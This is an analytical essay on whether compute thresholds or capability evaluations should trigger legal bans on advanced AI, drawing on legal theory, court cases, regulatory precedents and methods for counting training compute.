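# Compute Thresholds and Capability Evaluations as Legal Triggers for AI Prohibitions

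## What a legal trigger is and what tool-only proposals would forbid

A legal trigger is a condition in a law that, when met, brings a ban or a duty into effect. Laws and bills on artificial intelligence mostly use two kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, above which a legal consequence follows. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, and someone has to establish, usually by testing, whether a model reaches it. Most triggers in force today impose duties such as reporting and testing. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to go further by forbidding the most powerful systems outright and letting developers build only AI that remains a tool under human control.

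Such a law has to define the forbidden systems in words that a developer can apply when deciding whether to start a project, an inspector when looking at a data centre, and a judge when deciding whether to send someone to prison. That is hard to do. In early November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, banned superintelligence, meaning technology that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself autonomously. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, Dave Rollo, concedes that the city cannot currently enforce it, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when AI will cross it. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asked, "How will we know?"

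### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which for legal purposes one can picture as a very long list of numbers called weights. Nobody writes these weights by hand. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that during training, the network produces an output, a program scores it, and the training algorithm calculates which small changes to the weights would improve the score and makes them. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

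Developers first pretrain a general-purpose model to predict the next fragment of text, image or sound in a vast collection of data. They then train it further, partly by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, which shapes its behaviour and adds skills. During use, or inference, the weights usually stay fixed while the network computes answers. Developers also give the model tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, and add scaffolding, which is software that links several copies so that, for instance, one checks another's work.

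Each adjustment to a model and each answer it produces takes arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Aguirre put the training of models like GPT, Claude and Gemini at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. He estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, reaching that total would take around a billion years. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, and people often confuse it with FLOP. For example, Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, written for lawyers, misdescribes the statute's count of operations as operations per second. A training threshold counts total operations, regardless of how fast the chips ran.

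A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can complete a simulated cyberattack. It requires weights to test, so it can begin partway through training at the earliest. The same weights can produce different results depending on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability with tools, prompting or further training, and on how much computation testers let the model spend on each answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used roughly 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI, far more than a quick chat reply takes.

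### What tool AI includes

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. His essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of three properties: high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, and superintelligence exceeds that level. Tool AI covers the systems that lack at least one of the three properties.

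The *Engineering the future* chapter in the web edition of *Keep the Future Human* gives examples of permitted systems with only one of the three properties. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model can take on almost any subject, but with little skill and no power to act. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are also permitted, though Aguirre expects them to carry more risk and need a great deal of management. Examples include a limited but trustworthy personal assistant that runs errands and a brilliant "oracle" that answers questions on anything but takes no action itself.

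An AI system can be a tool and still be dangerous. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw can cut off a leg, but unlike the tiger, it is dangerous only once someone picks it up.

This is a good way to sort examples but a poor way to draft a statute, because all three properties are matters of degree. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents. The properties can also change after training ends. If someone connects the oracle to a browser and a code interpreter, and writes a loop that feeds its answers back to it as instructions, it starts to act even though its weights haven't changed. The diagram of three overlapping circles doesn't show whether the developer or the customer has then built the forbidden system.

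Aguirre also requires that humans keep meaningful control. People should make the key decisions, and where a system acts autonomously, its developer should guarantee limits on what it can do, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields routinely publish such figures. For AI, Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour, but he admits that these are feasible today only for quite short programs and simple properties. If a tool-only law used this guarantee as its test, very few large models could pass for now.

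### Prohibited development and managed development

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre separates development that governments must prohibit from development that they must manage, so one definition doesn't have to cover both. The prohibited part is mainly a runaway to superintelligence. For this he wants definitions "as crisp as possible", verification and enforcement that work in practice, and an international agreement, since a developer can escape a local ban by moving. Bloomington's ordinance has this weakness, and Rollo hopes that hundreds of copies would push higher governments to act. The managed part is general, powerful AI of the sort that already exists. Grey areas are unavoidable there, and Aguirre relies on strong institutions to deal with them.

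He proposes hard limits on compute to prevent superintelligence, including a cap on the total that goes into a model, initially 10^27 FLOP. For systems that approach the triple combination, he proposes liability and licensing. A developer whose system is highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for harm without proof of fault. The developer could avoid that heavier liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, an exemption known as a safe harbour.

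So even the most prominent advocate of tool AI would not forbid all AI that isn't a tool. Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to stop an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He hopes that companies facing the liability will choose not to build one, and he would let judges order a halt where the danger is clear. A legislator who wanted to forbid everything at the triple intersection would need a more precise test for it than Aguirre provides.

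### Duty, licence and ban

A legal provision combines a trigger with a consequence, which here can be a duty, a licence requirement or a ban. A duty lets the developer proceed but requires something along the way, such as publishing a safety plan. A licence requirement stops the developer until an authority approves. A ban stops the developer outright. These categories can overlap. A licence whose conditions nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and so does a "pause" for as long as it lasts.

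Any trigger will sometimes fire on the wrong system. Suppose a landlord who is afraid of bites forbids dogs over 20 kilograms. The rule is overinclusive because it keeps out a placid Labrador, and underinclusive because it lets in a terrier that bites. Weight is easy to check and is related to danger, but doesn't measure it directly. Likewise, a compute threshold would catch a gigantic model that only predicts the weather, and would miss a small model distilled from a large one, meaning trained to reproduce the large model's abilities.

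How serious these mistakes are depends on the legal consequence. Let B be the benefit of a harmless system, H the expected harm from a dangerous one, C the cost of complying with a duty, and r the fraction of H that the duty prevents.

- If a duty falls on the harmless system by mistake, the loss is C. If it misses the dangerous one, the loss is rH, the reduction in harm that the duty would have achieved.
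- If a ban falls on the harmless system by mistake, the loss is B. If it misses the dangerous one, the loss is H.

Any project worth continuing under the duty has B larger than C, and r is less than one because paperwork doesn't remove all the danger. Both errors therefore do more harm under a ban. Legislators can set a low threshold for a duty, even if it catches many harmless systems, because the developers only have to file some reports. They have to set the threshold for a ban more carefully. A licence falls in between, since a rough trigger only starts an examination, and a competent examiner can approve the weather model after some delay.

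Supporters of a ban can reply that H is so large that B hardly matters, since losing a few weather models is minor if uncontrollable AI could end human civilisation. Aguirre adds that the benefits are mostly postponed, because people can build the system later, once they know how to do it safely, and tools will deliver most of the gains in the meantime. He does count slower progress in medicine as "a real cost". The argument is strong for anyone who accepts his estimate of the danger, but his opponents dispute that estimate, and an estimate of H that nobody can check is an awkward basis for a criminal offence. Even if he is right about the danger, a badly drawn ban that misses its target leaves all of H in place.

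### What the law forbids in late 2026

No country or state appears to have banned training above a stated amount of compute. The enacted laws instead use thresholds to impose duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act, which classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk and puts stricter requirements on their providers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists among the state laws in force since 1 January 2026, is a disclosure law, as its title suggests.

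New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, with agreed amendments still to follow, covered developers who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent over $100 million on computing. According to Mondaq, such a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, conduct an annual review and undergo an outside audit. These requirements are a nuisance, but a company that has already spent $100 million on computing can afford them.

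The proposals that would stop development are still bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a ban, a licensing requirement and a pause. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by capability. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Under the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place, and the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations.

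The EU's law uses the same number, but crossing it there brings extra obligations, whereas crossing it under the House bill would halt work. Readers therefore learn very little from the fact that a law "uses a 10^25 threshold" unless they also know what happens above it.

Both versions of the American bill remain in committee, while the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the government to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), ministers do not consider it the right approach. Of these, only Bloomington has enacted a ban. It is worded by capability, and its author says the city can't yet enforce it.

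### Two candidates and three questions

A law against dangerous AI could limit risk directly instead of using computation or test scores. Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They call such a limit a risk threshold and regard it as the ideal in theory. But because estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They would keep compute as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

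Their advice is about extra safety measures, for which a rough filter is acceptable. For a ban, the choice between compute and capability depends on three questions.

One criterion for a legal trigger is certainty, meaning that the developer, the inspector and the judge get the same answer. Compute meets it better than capability does, because a finding about capability depends on which tests someone ran and how hard they tried to elicit the capability. Aguirre argues that people can count and audit compute with relatively little ambiguity once good accounting rules exist.

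Capability evaluations, however, track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, because compute is, in Aguirre's phrase, "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". He grants that better algorithms might one day make the amount of compute largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on capability or risk instead.

Regulators can apply a compute threshold earlier than a capability evaluation, because a developer can forecast the compute for a training run before it starts. An evaluator needs a model to test, and by then the developer has already built what the law was supposed to prevent. Aguirre thinks this order is dangerous in itself, because a company that has spent a fortune on a system is under enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it before the regulator decides.

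## Fixed rules and open standards in law

Choosing between compute thresholds and capability evaluations is an instance of the choice in legal drafting between rules and standards. Legislators fix the content of a bright-line rule in advance, so applying it takes little judgement. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable risk", gets its content when somebody applies it to a case. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrates the difference with a police officer. An officer told to ticket everyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour only has to establish how fast a car was going, while one told to "ensure safe driving" also has to decide what counts as safe.

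A compute threshold is a fixed rule, like a speed limit, while a capability threshold is usually closer to an open standard, like "ensure safe driving". A regulator can make a capability threshold more rule-like by specifying the test and the pass mark. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a threshold this precise suits an agency's regulations better than a statute.

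### Kaplow's cost argument

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of when to gather information. Under a rule, legislators find out which speeds are dangerous, or which chemicals poison a river, before anyone acts. Under a standard, a judge finds out afterwards, and in the meantime people have to guess what the judge will conclude.

Rules take more work to write than standards, because the drafters have to investigate every situation they want to cover, including some that will never arise. A standard such as "take reasonable care" takes little time to draft. But standards are harder to follow, because people deciding what to do must either pay a lawyer to predict how a court will apply the standard or act without a prediction. Standards also take more work to enforce, because the court has to decide what the law required as well as establish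 the facts, which is all it has to do under a rule.

The balance depends on how often the question comes up. Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, n the number of times somebody has to work out how the law applies to a plan, and a the saving in advice each time. Let m be the number of disputes that reach a court and e the saving in each. The rule is cheaper overall when

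na + me > W.

The government pays W once, but the savings recur. If working out a sensible speed limit costs $50 million and the limit saves each of 30 million drivers $2 worth of uncertainty, it pays for itself. A rule that cost as much to work out, but covered a chemical only three factories use, would have to save each factory almost $17 million. The government would do better to tell those factories to be careful and deal with any accident in court.

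Kaplow adds that more people comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. When they can't, *Legal Considerations* points out, some companies take expensive precautions that nobody wanted, and others break the law by accident and are punished. The public also gets weaker protection and more litigation.

A standard can become something like a rule over time. Once a court has held that a practice is unreasonable, other companies can read the judgment. This works well for road accidents because courts hear thousands of such cases.

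### Applying the argument to frontier training

Kaplow's reasoning seems to favor a standard over a rule here, because very few firms train frontier models. If ten companies each started five large training runs a year, a rule that cost $50 million to research would have to save $1 million on each of the 50 decisions to pay for itself within a year. That is possible, since companies that spend hundreds of millions on a model might well spend that much per decision on lawyers and testers. But legislators can't currently find out how much compute makes a model dangerous, however much they spend on research.

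Legislators have avoided this problem by choosing numbers without doing the research. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Legal Considerations*, the figure was chosen partly because the most capable models of the time had used 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so there was no experience with models above the threshold. Setting a threshold this way takes little research and is a sensible way to decide who should file a report. It is a weak basis for deciding what to forbid, because models do not necessarily become dangerous at the point where experience with them ends.

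Counting only the companies at the frontier also gives too low a number, because everyone who might fall under the law has to work out whether they do. A ban on "dangerously capable" models would raise that question for university groups, start-ups and anyone who modifies somebody else's model. A threshold of 10^26 operations would settle it immediately for nearly all of them, because they could never afford such a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, lists this among the main advantages of compute, because regulators can single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies and academics. A ban on superintelligence alone would cause less worry, since developers of ordinary systems such as spam filters know that their products aren't superintelligent.

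Irreversible harm is a much stronger reason to prefer a rule. Courts apply standards after the harm has occurred. That is tolerable when a driver breaks someone's leg, because the driver can pay compensation and other drivers can learn from the judgment. If the harm that supporters of a ban fear occurs, nobody will be able to sue. Even in a lesser disaster, the damages could far exceed what the company owns, so the threat of paying them would deter it too little. And because there are so few firms, there may be no earlier judgment to learn from.

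Developers need advance notice for the same reason, and also for their own sake. They commit the money for a training run before it starts, and only a compute rule lets them know by then whether the prohibition will apply.

These arguments count against a standard that courts enforce after the event, but much less against one that an official applies beforehand. American regulators judge whether each new drug is safe and effective, on its own evidence, before the company may sell it. With 50 training runs a year, individual examination would be feasible, but before training there is no model to examine.

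### The price of a blunt rule

Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. Lawmakers who set the minimum driving age at sixteen want responsible drivers, and they know that some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some forty-year-olds are not. If a police officer may let a careful fifteen-year-old drive on, the age limit is only a rule of thumb. It becomes a rule in Schauer's sense when officials apply it even where it leads to the wrong result.

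Anyone who proposes a compute cap has to accept that it will sometimes give the wrong answer. If an inspector could approve any model above a cap of 10^27 FLOP that seemed harmless, the inspector would be applying a standard of harmlessness, and the cap would only determine which models need inspection. A fixed cap is blunter, but it gives the legislator control over who decides. Schauer sees rules largely as devices for allocating power, and a fixed cap takes the decision away from an inspector who might be short of staff or expertise, or hoping for a job at the company.

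In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow attributes bluntness to simplicity, which he separates from the question of when the law's content is decided. Legislators can write a detailed rule in advance, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Executive Order 14110 added a little detail by setting a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each such refinement makes the rule fit better, but it also takes more work to write and gives developers another boundary to argue about.

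Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, favours letting officials and citizens relax a rule where it is too rigid, as long as the law treats this revision as legitimate. Waiving a duty to file reports does little damage, but a waiver from a ban on training would be worth billions of dollars to its holder, and every competitor would ask for one.

Stretching a rule beyond its wording seems more serious than making an exception to it. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a sign forbidding dogs. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest use of authority. Turning away a customer with a bear is probably what the owner wanted too, but the sign mentions only dogs, and an official who enforces it against bears has in effect written a new rule. Schauer warns that this intuition depends on how much one fears mistaken uses of official power. It is strongest in criminal law, where the customer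 with the bear could go to prison.

### Fair notice

Under the U.S. Constitution, courts refuse to enforce a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in their locality or face criminal penalties. Wages varied from job to job, and it was unclear how far a locality extended. The Court struck the law down because people "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

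The doctrine also protects people from arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what that meant. Fred Cate's question about Bloomington's ban on superintelligence, "How will we know?", raises both concerns. A developer can't tell when it has broken the ordinance, and a prosecutor could choose a developer to charge and then define superintelligence to fit the case.

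The Supreme Court said in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, because a fine is easier to recover from than a prison sentence. It also tolerates more in the regulation of business, because companies can consult the law before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can make up for some vagueness. Frontier developers have excellent lawyers and frequent contact with governments, so a court would probably be less receptive to a vagueness challenge from them than from an ordinary person.

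The doctrine also allows some criminal standards. Since *Nash v. United States* (1913), people have gone to prison under American antitrust law for restraining trade unduly, which is a matter of degree. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court objected to a federal statute that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to another person. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk, which the Court found hopelessly uncertain. It added that it saw no problem with asking how risky a person's actual conduct had been.

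A ban on releasing a model that can carry out a specified cyberattack applies to a real model that people can test. A ban on starting any project that might lead to superintelligence requires the court to imagine a model, which makes it closer to the clause struck down in *Johnson*. The bans that act earliest, which supporters most want, are therefore the most at risk of being struck down as vague if legislators define them by capability.

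### Drink-driving

Britain forbids drunk driving in two ways. Drivers commit one offence if they are unfit to drive through drink or drugs, and a separate offence if the concentration of alcohol in their body exceeds a fixed limit. In England and Wales the limit is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. Parliament introduced a numerical limit in 1967. Until then, prosecutors had to persuade a court that drink had affected the driver's control of the car, and defendants could dispute each sign of it. Now a machine's measurement resolves most of the dispute, and a driver above the limit is guilty even if he drives well.

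Parliament kept the older offence of driving while impaired by drink alongside the fixed limit, so a driver who is under the limit but weaving across the road can still be convicted. American states also combine the two. Few people object that the limit is unfair to those who tolerate alcohol well, since alcohol impairs nearly everyone at that level and people rarely have a pressing need to drive after drinking that much.

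The blood alcohol limit works because blood alcohol tracks the danger closely and continues to do so over time. Washington State set a limit of 5 nanograms per millilitre of blood for THC, the main active ingredient in cannabis, but blood THC is a poor guide to impairment and can linger in frequent users long after the effect has worn off. A compute cap might work like the alcohol limit at first but become a poor guide to danger, like the THC limit, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation.

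### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act controls drugs by listing them. Chemists can slightly alter a listed molecule, keep its effect and sell a drug that isn't on the list. In 1986 Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, which treats a drug meant for human consumption as banned if it is "substantially similar" to one of the most strictly controlled substances in chemical structure and in actual or claimed effect. Some AI bills use the same technique, with clauses that cover any model that performs like those above the compute threshold.

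Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", which are synthetic stimulants, through a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. A jury convicted him under the analogue law and the judge sentenced him to 33 months. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove knowledge in one of two ways. It could show that the defendant knew the drug was illegal under federal drug law, even if he didn't know what it was. Or it could show that he knew which substance he was selling, including the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law. The Court sent the case back because the jury instructions had required less. It also rejected the argument that the statute was too vague without a stricter test, because the knowledge requirement eased that concern.

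So courts can uphold a similarity clause, but it is hard to apply. Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity, and experts can give conflicting testimony at trial. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the definition unconstitutionally vague as applied to one drug, after scientists disagreed about whether its structure resembled that of a listed one. Experts would have at least as much room to disagree about whether two AI systems are similar.

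A drug dealer generally knows what his product does, since his customers buy it for the effect, but an AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it. A criminal ban that requires knowledge would therefore reward the developer who tests least. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor then has to prove that the company strongly suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. A ban of this type therefore needs a separate duty to test.

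### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 31 March 1976, neither country was to test a nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was clear, but compliance was hard to verify because each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far away.

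The same bomb shakes the ground by different amounts in different rock. The old, hard rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbed less of the seismic waves than the ground beneath Nevada, so applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the yield limit, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with it. The CIA revised its method in 1986, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields.

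The two governments had foreseen some of this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because even the country testing a bomb can't predict its yield exactly. The quarrel subsided after 1988, when each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with a cable in the ground. A new protocol added measurements of this kind and on-site inspections, and the treaty came into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

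*The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that there is no agreed standard for what to count when measuring a training run, even though computer records should make a run easier to measure than an explosion. Many estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts work such as fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Two honest inspectors with the same records could therefore disagree about whether a model exceeds a cap.

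### Chips just below the line

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded a set level of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's speed at AI arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

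Nvidia had broken no law, since it built what the rule allowed. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the data-exchange condition and added a test of performance relative to chip size, so the rule covered both products. *Legal Considerations* notes that the department waived the usual 30-day waiting period for this change. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less processing power and very fast memory, and sold it until the government required a licence for it too in April 2025.

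Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia needed to change only one. New York's RAISE Act, as signed, also required both a minimum number of operations and a minimum spend, so a developer could fall outside the law without trying to when computing becomes cheaper. Advances in computing had also made an earlier American rule outdated. *Legal Considerations* describes how export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon became fast enough to qualify, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly.

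### What the precedents predict for AI

Under a compute cap, developers would train up to the limit and improve their models through whatever the count omitted. If a cap of 10^27 FLOP covered only pretraining, developers would probably pretrain with about 9×10^26 FLOP and then do unusually long further training. A broader count would close that gap but give inspectors more to measure, so disputes would centre on records and accounting. Prosecutors would seldom have trouble explaining what the law meant, but they might be efficiently enforcing a threshold that no longer tracked danger.

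A ban defined by capability would lead to few prosecutions, and most of those would be slow disputes between experts. Developers could not get around the ban by changing one specification, but they would have good reason to avoid testing and to describe their products modestly. Juries would probably hesitate to convict an engineer on disputed test results.

Criminal penalties would fit such a ban better as a second step. A regulator could first order a named company to stop a named project, based on evidence about that system, and the company could challenge the order in court. If the company carried on, the crime would be disobeying the order, and its executives could hardly claim that they didn't know what it forbade.

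## How training compute is counted and checked

A compute cap gives legal certainty only if the developer, the inspector and the judge can agree on how much compute a training run used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think they generally can. They list six features that suit training compute to regulation:

- It tracks risk, because models that used more compute tend to be more capable, although this link has weakened as training methods have changed.
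- It is easy to measure, since it is a single number that a developer can work out from the model's design or from hardware records.
- It is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a worse model. A score on a particular benchmark is much easier to adjust.
- Developers can estimate it before training starts.
- Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the developer's code or data.
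- It tracks cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the computing bill for 10^26 operations at about $70 million.

They were defending compute only as an initial filter, and a ban puts far more weight on the number.

### Two ways to count

One method works from the model's design. It multiplies the operations in one training step, meaning one adjustment of the weights, by the number of steps. For most text models there is a shortcut:

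C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short words and word fragments) that the model processes in training. Each token takes about two operations per weight when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion weights trained on 52 trillion tokens would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

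The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × T

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each, U is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve) and T is the time in seconds. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40 per cent. The total is

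100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to determine, because chips stand idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and invoices don't show this idle time. The worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an assumed figure of 50 per cent.

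If utilisation in the example was 30 per cent, the total falls to 2.3 × 10^26. If it was 50 per cent, the total rises to 3.9 × 10^26. Both totals are above a threshold of 10^26, and the run would fall below that line only if utilisation was under 13 per cent. Both are also below the cap of 10^27 that Aguirre proposes, which the run would not reach even at 100 per cent. If the company had 300,000 chips, however, the total would be 9.3 × 10^26 at 40 per cent utilisation and over the cap at 43 per cent, so a difference of three percentage points in the developer's own estimate would determine whether anyone had committed a crime.

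The two methods also give different results. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared them on 23 models in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product). A large gap between the figures would be a reason to investigate.

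Honest estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely, as they do for DeepSeek's V3. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The shortcut of counting six FLOP per weight per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller number of weights, which is the right one, and 6 × 10^25 with the larger. The company also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50 per cent utilisation. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An inspector who used the 8-bit speed would get 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

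The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is adequate for a duty to notify, but under a cap of 10^27, a developer could honestly declare 9 × 10^26 after using 1.17 × 10^27. Legislators could require the declared figure plus the margin to stay below the cap, which would limit declarations to about 7.7 × 10^26. A cap would also give developers a reason to stop just below it, whereas Heim and Koessler's argument that the exact counting method is not critical depends on developers continuing to pass the threshold. They reasoned that the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, which would soon make any small error unimportant.

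### What belongs in the total

Anyone using either formula must decide which computation to count. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent in any large model they knew of. They recommended counting only pre-training, partly because remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden.

Developers have begun to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model was used after pre-training. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five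 months in 2025 and could soon make up most of the total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. California's law also counts training done after pre-training.

The table compares the Commission's rules with Appendix A of Aguirre's essay and with the *Issue Brief* on measuring compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers.

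| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, unless the data is public | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model for distillation | Does not count | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's attempts | Does not count | No explicit rule | Counts, by his general definition |
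| Abandoned runs | Do not count if only people learned from them | Do not count | Do not count if a person chose to drop them |
| Models merged into one | Compute for all of them counts | Counts together only after some joint training | Counts, by his general definition |
| Repeating a calculation to save memory | Does not count | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Number precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | No explicit rule |

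Aguirre's definition is the widest. He counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back through other models to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The Commission also starts broadly, saying that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it exempts several things that plainly do contribute.

In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at a task can take far more computation than training on them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play because the games were of little use for training any other model.

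Synthetic data, which is training material that another model wrote, raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It exempts publicly available synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Aguirre makes no such exception. Much recent web text came from chatbots, so under a literal reading of his definition, a developer who trained on it would have to add the compute that went into those chatbots.

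The counting rules differ most on distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Aguirre counts the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, and the Commission does not. Under a cap, the teacher would have to be legal too, so the Commission's rule would not allow a teacher above the cap, but a developer could train ten teachers just below it and distil all of them into one student. Aguirre's rule would prevent this, but it could ban a student while allowing its more capable teacher. If a teacher used 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP and a small student needed another 2 × 10^25, the student's total would be 1.01 × 10^27, which is over the cap, while the teacher would be legal.

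All three leave out abandoned runs in some form, so a company can train twenty versions of a model and declare only the one it keeps. Aguirre leaves them out only if a person does the choosing, so the runs would count if software chose which version to keep. That will matter more as developers hand experiments over to AI.

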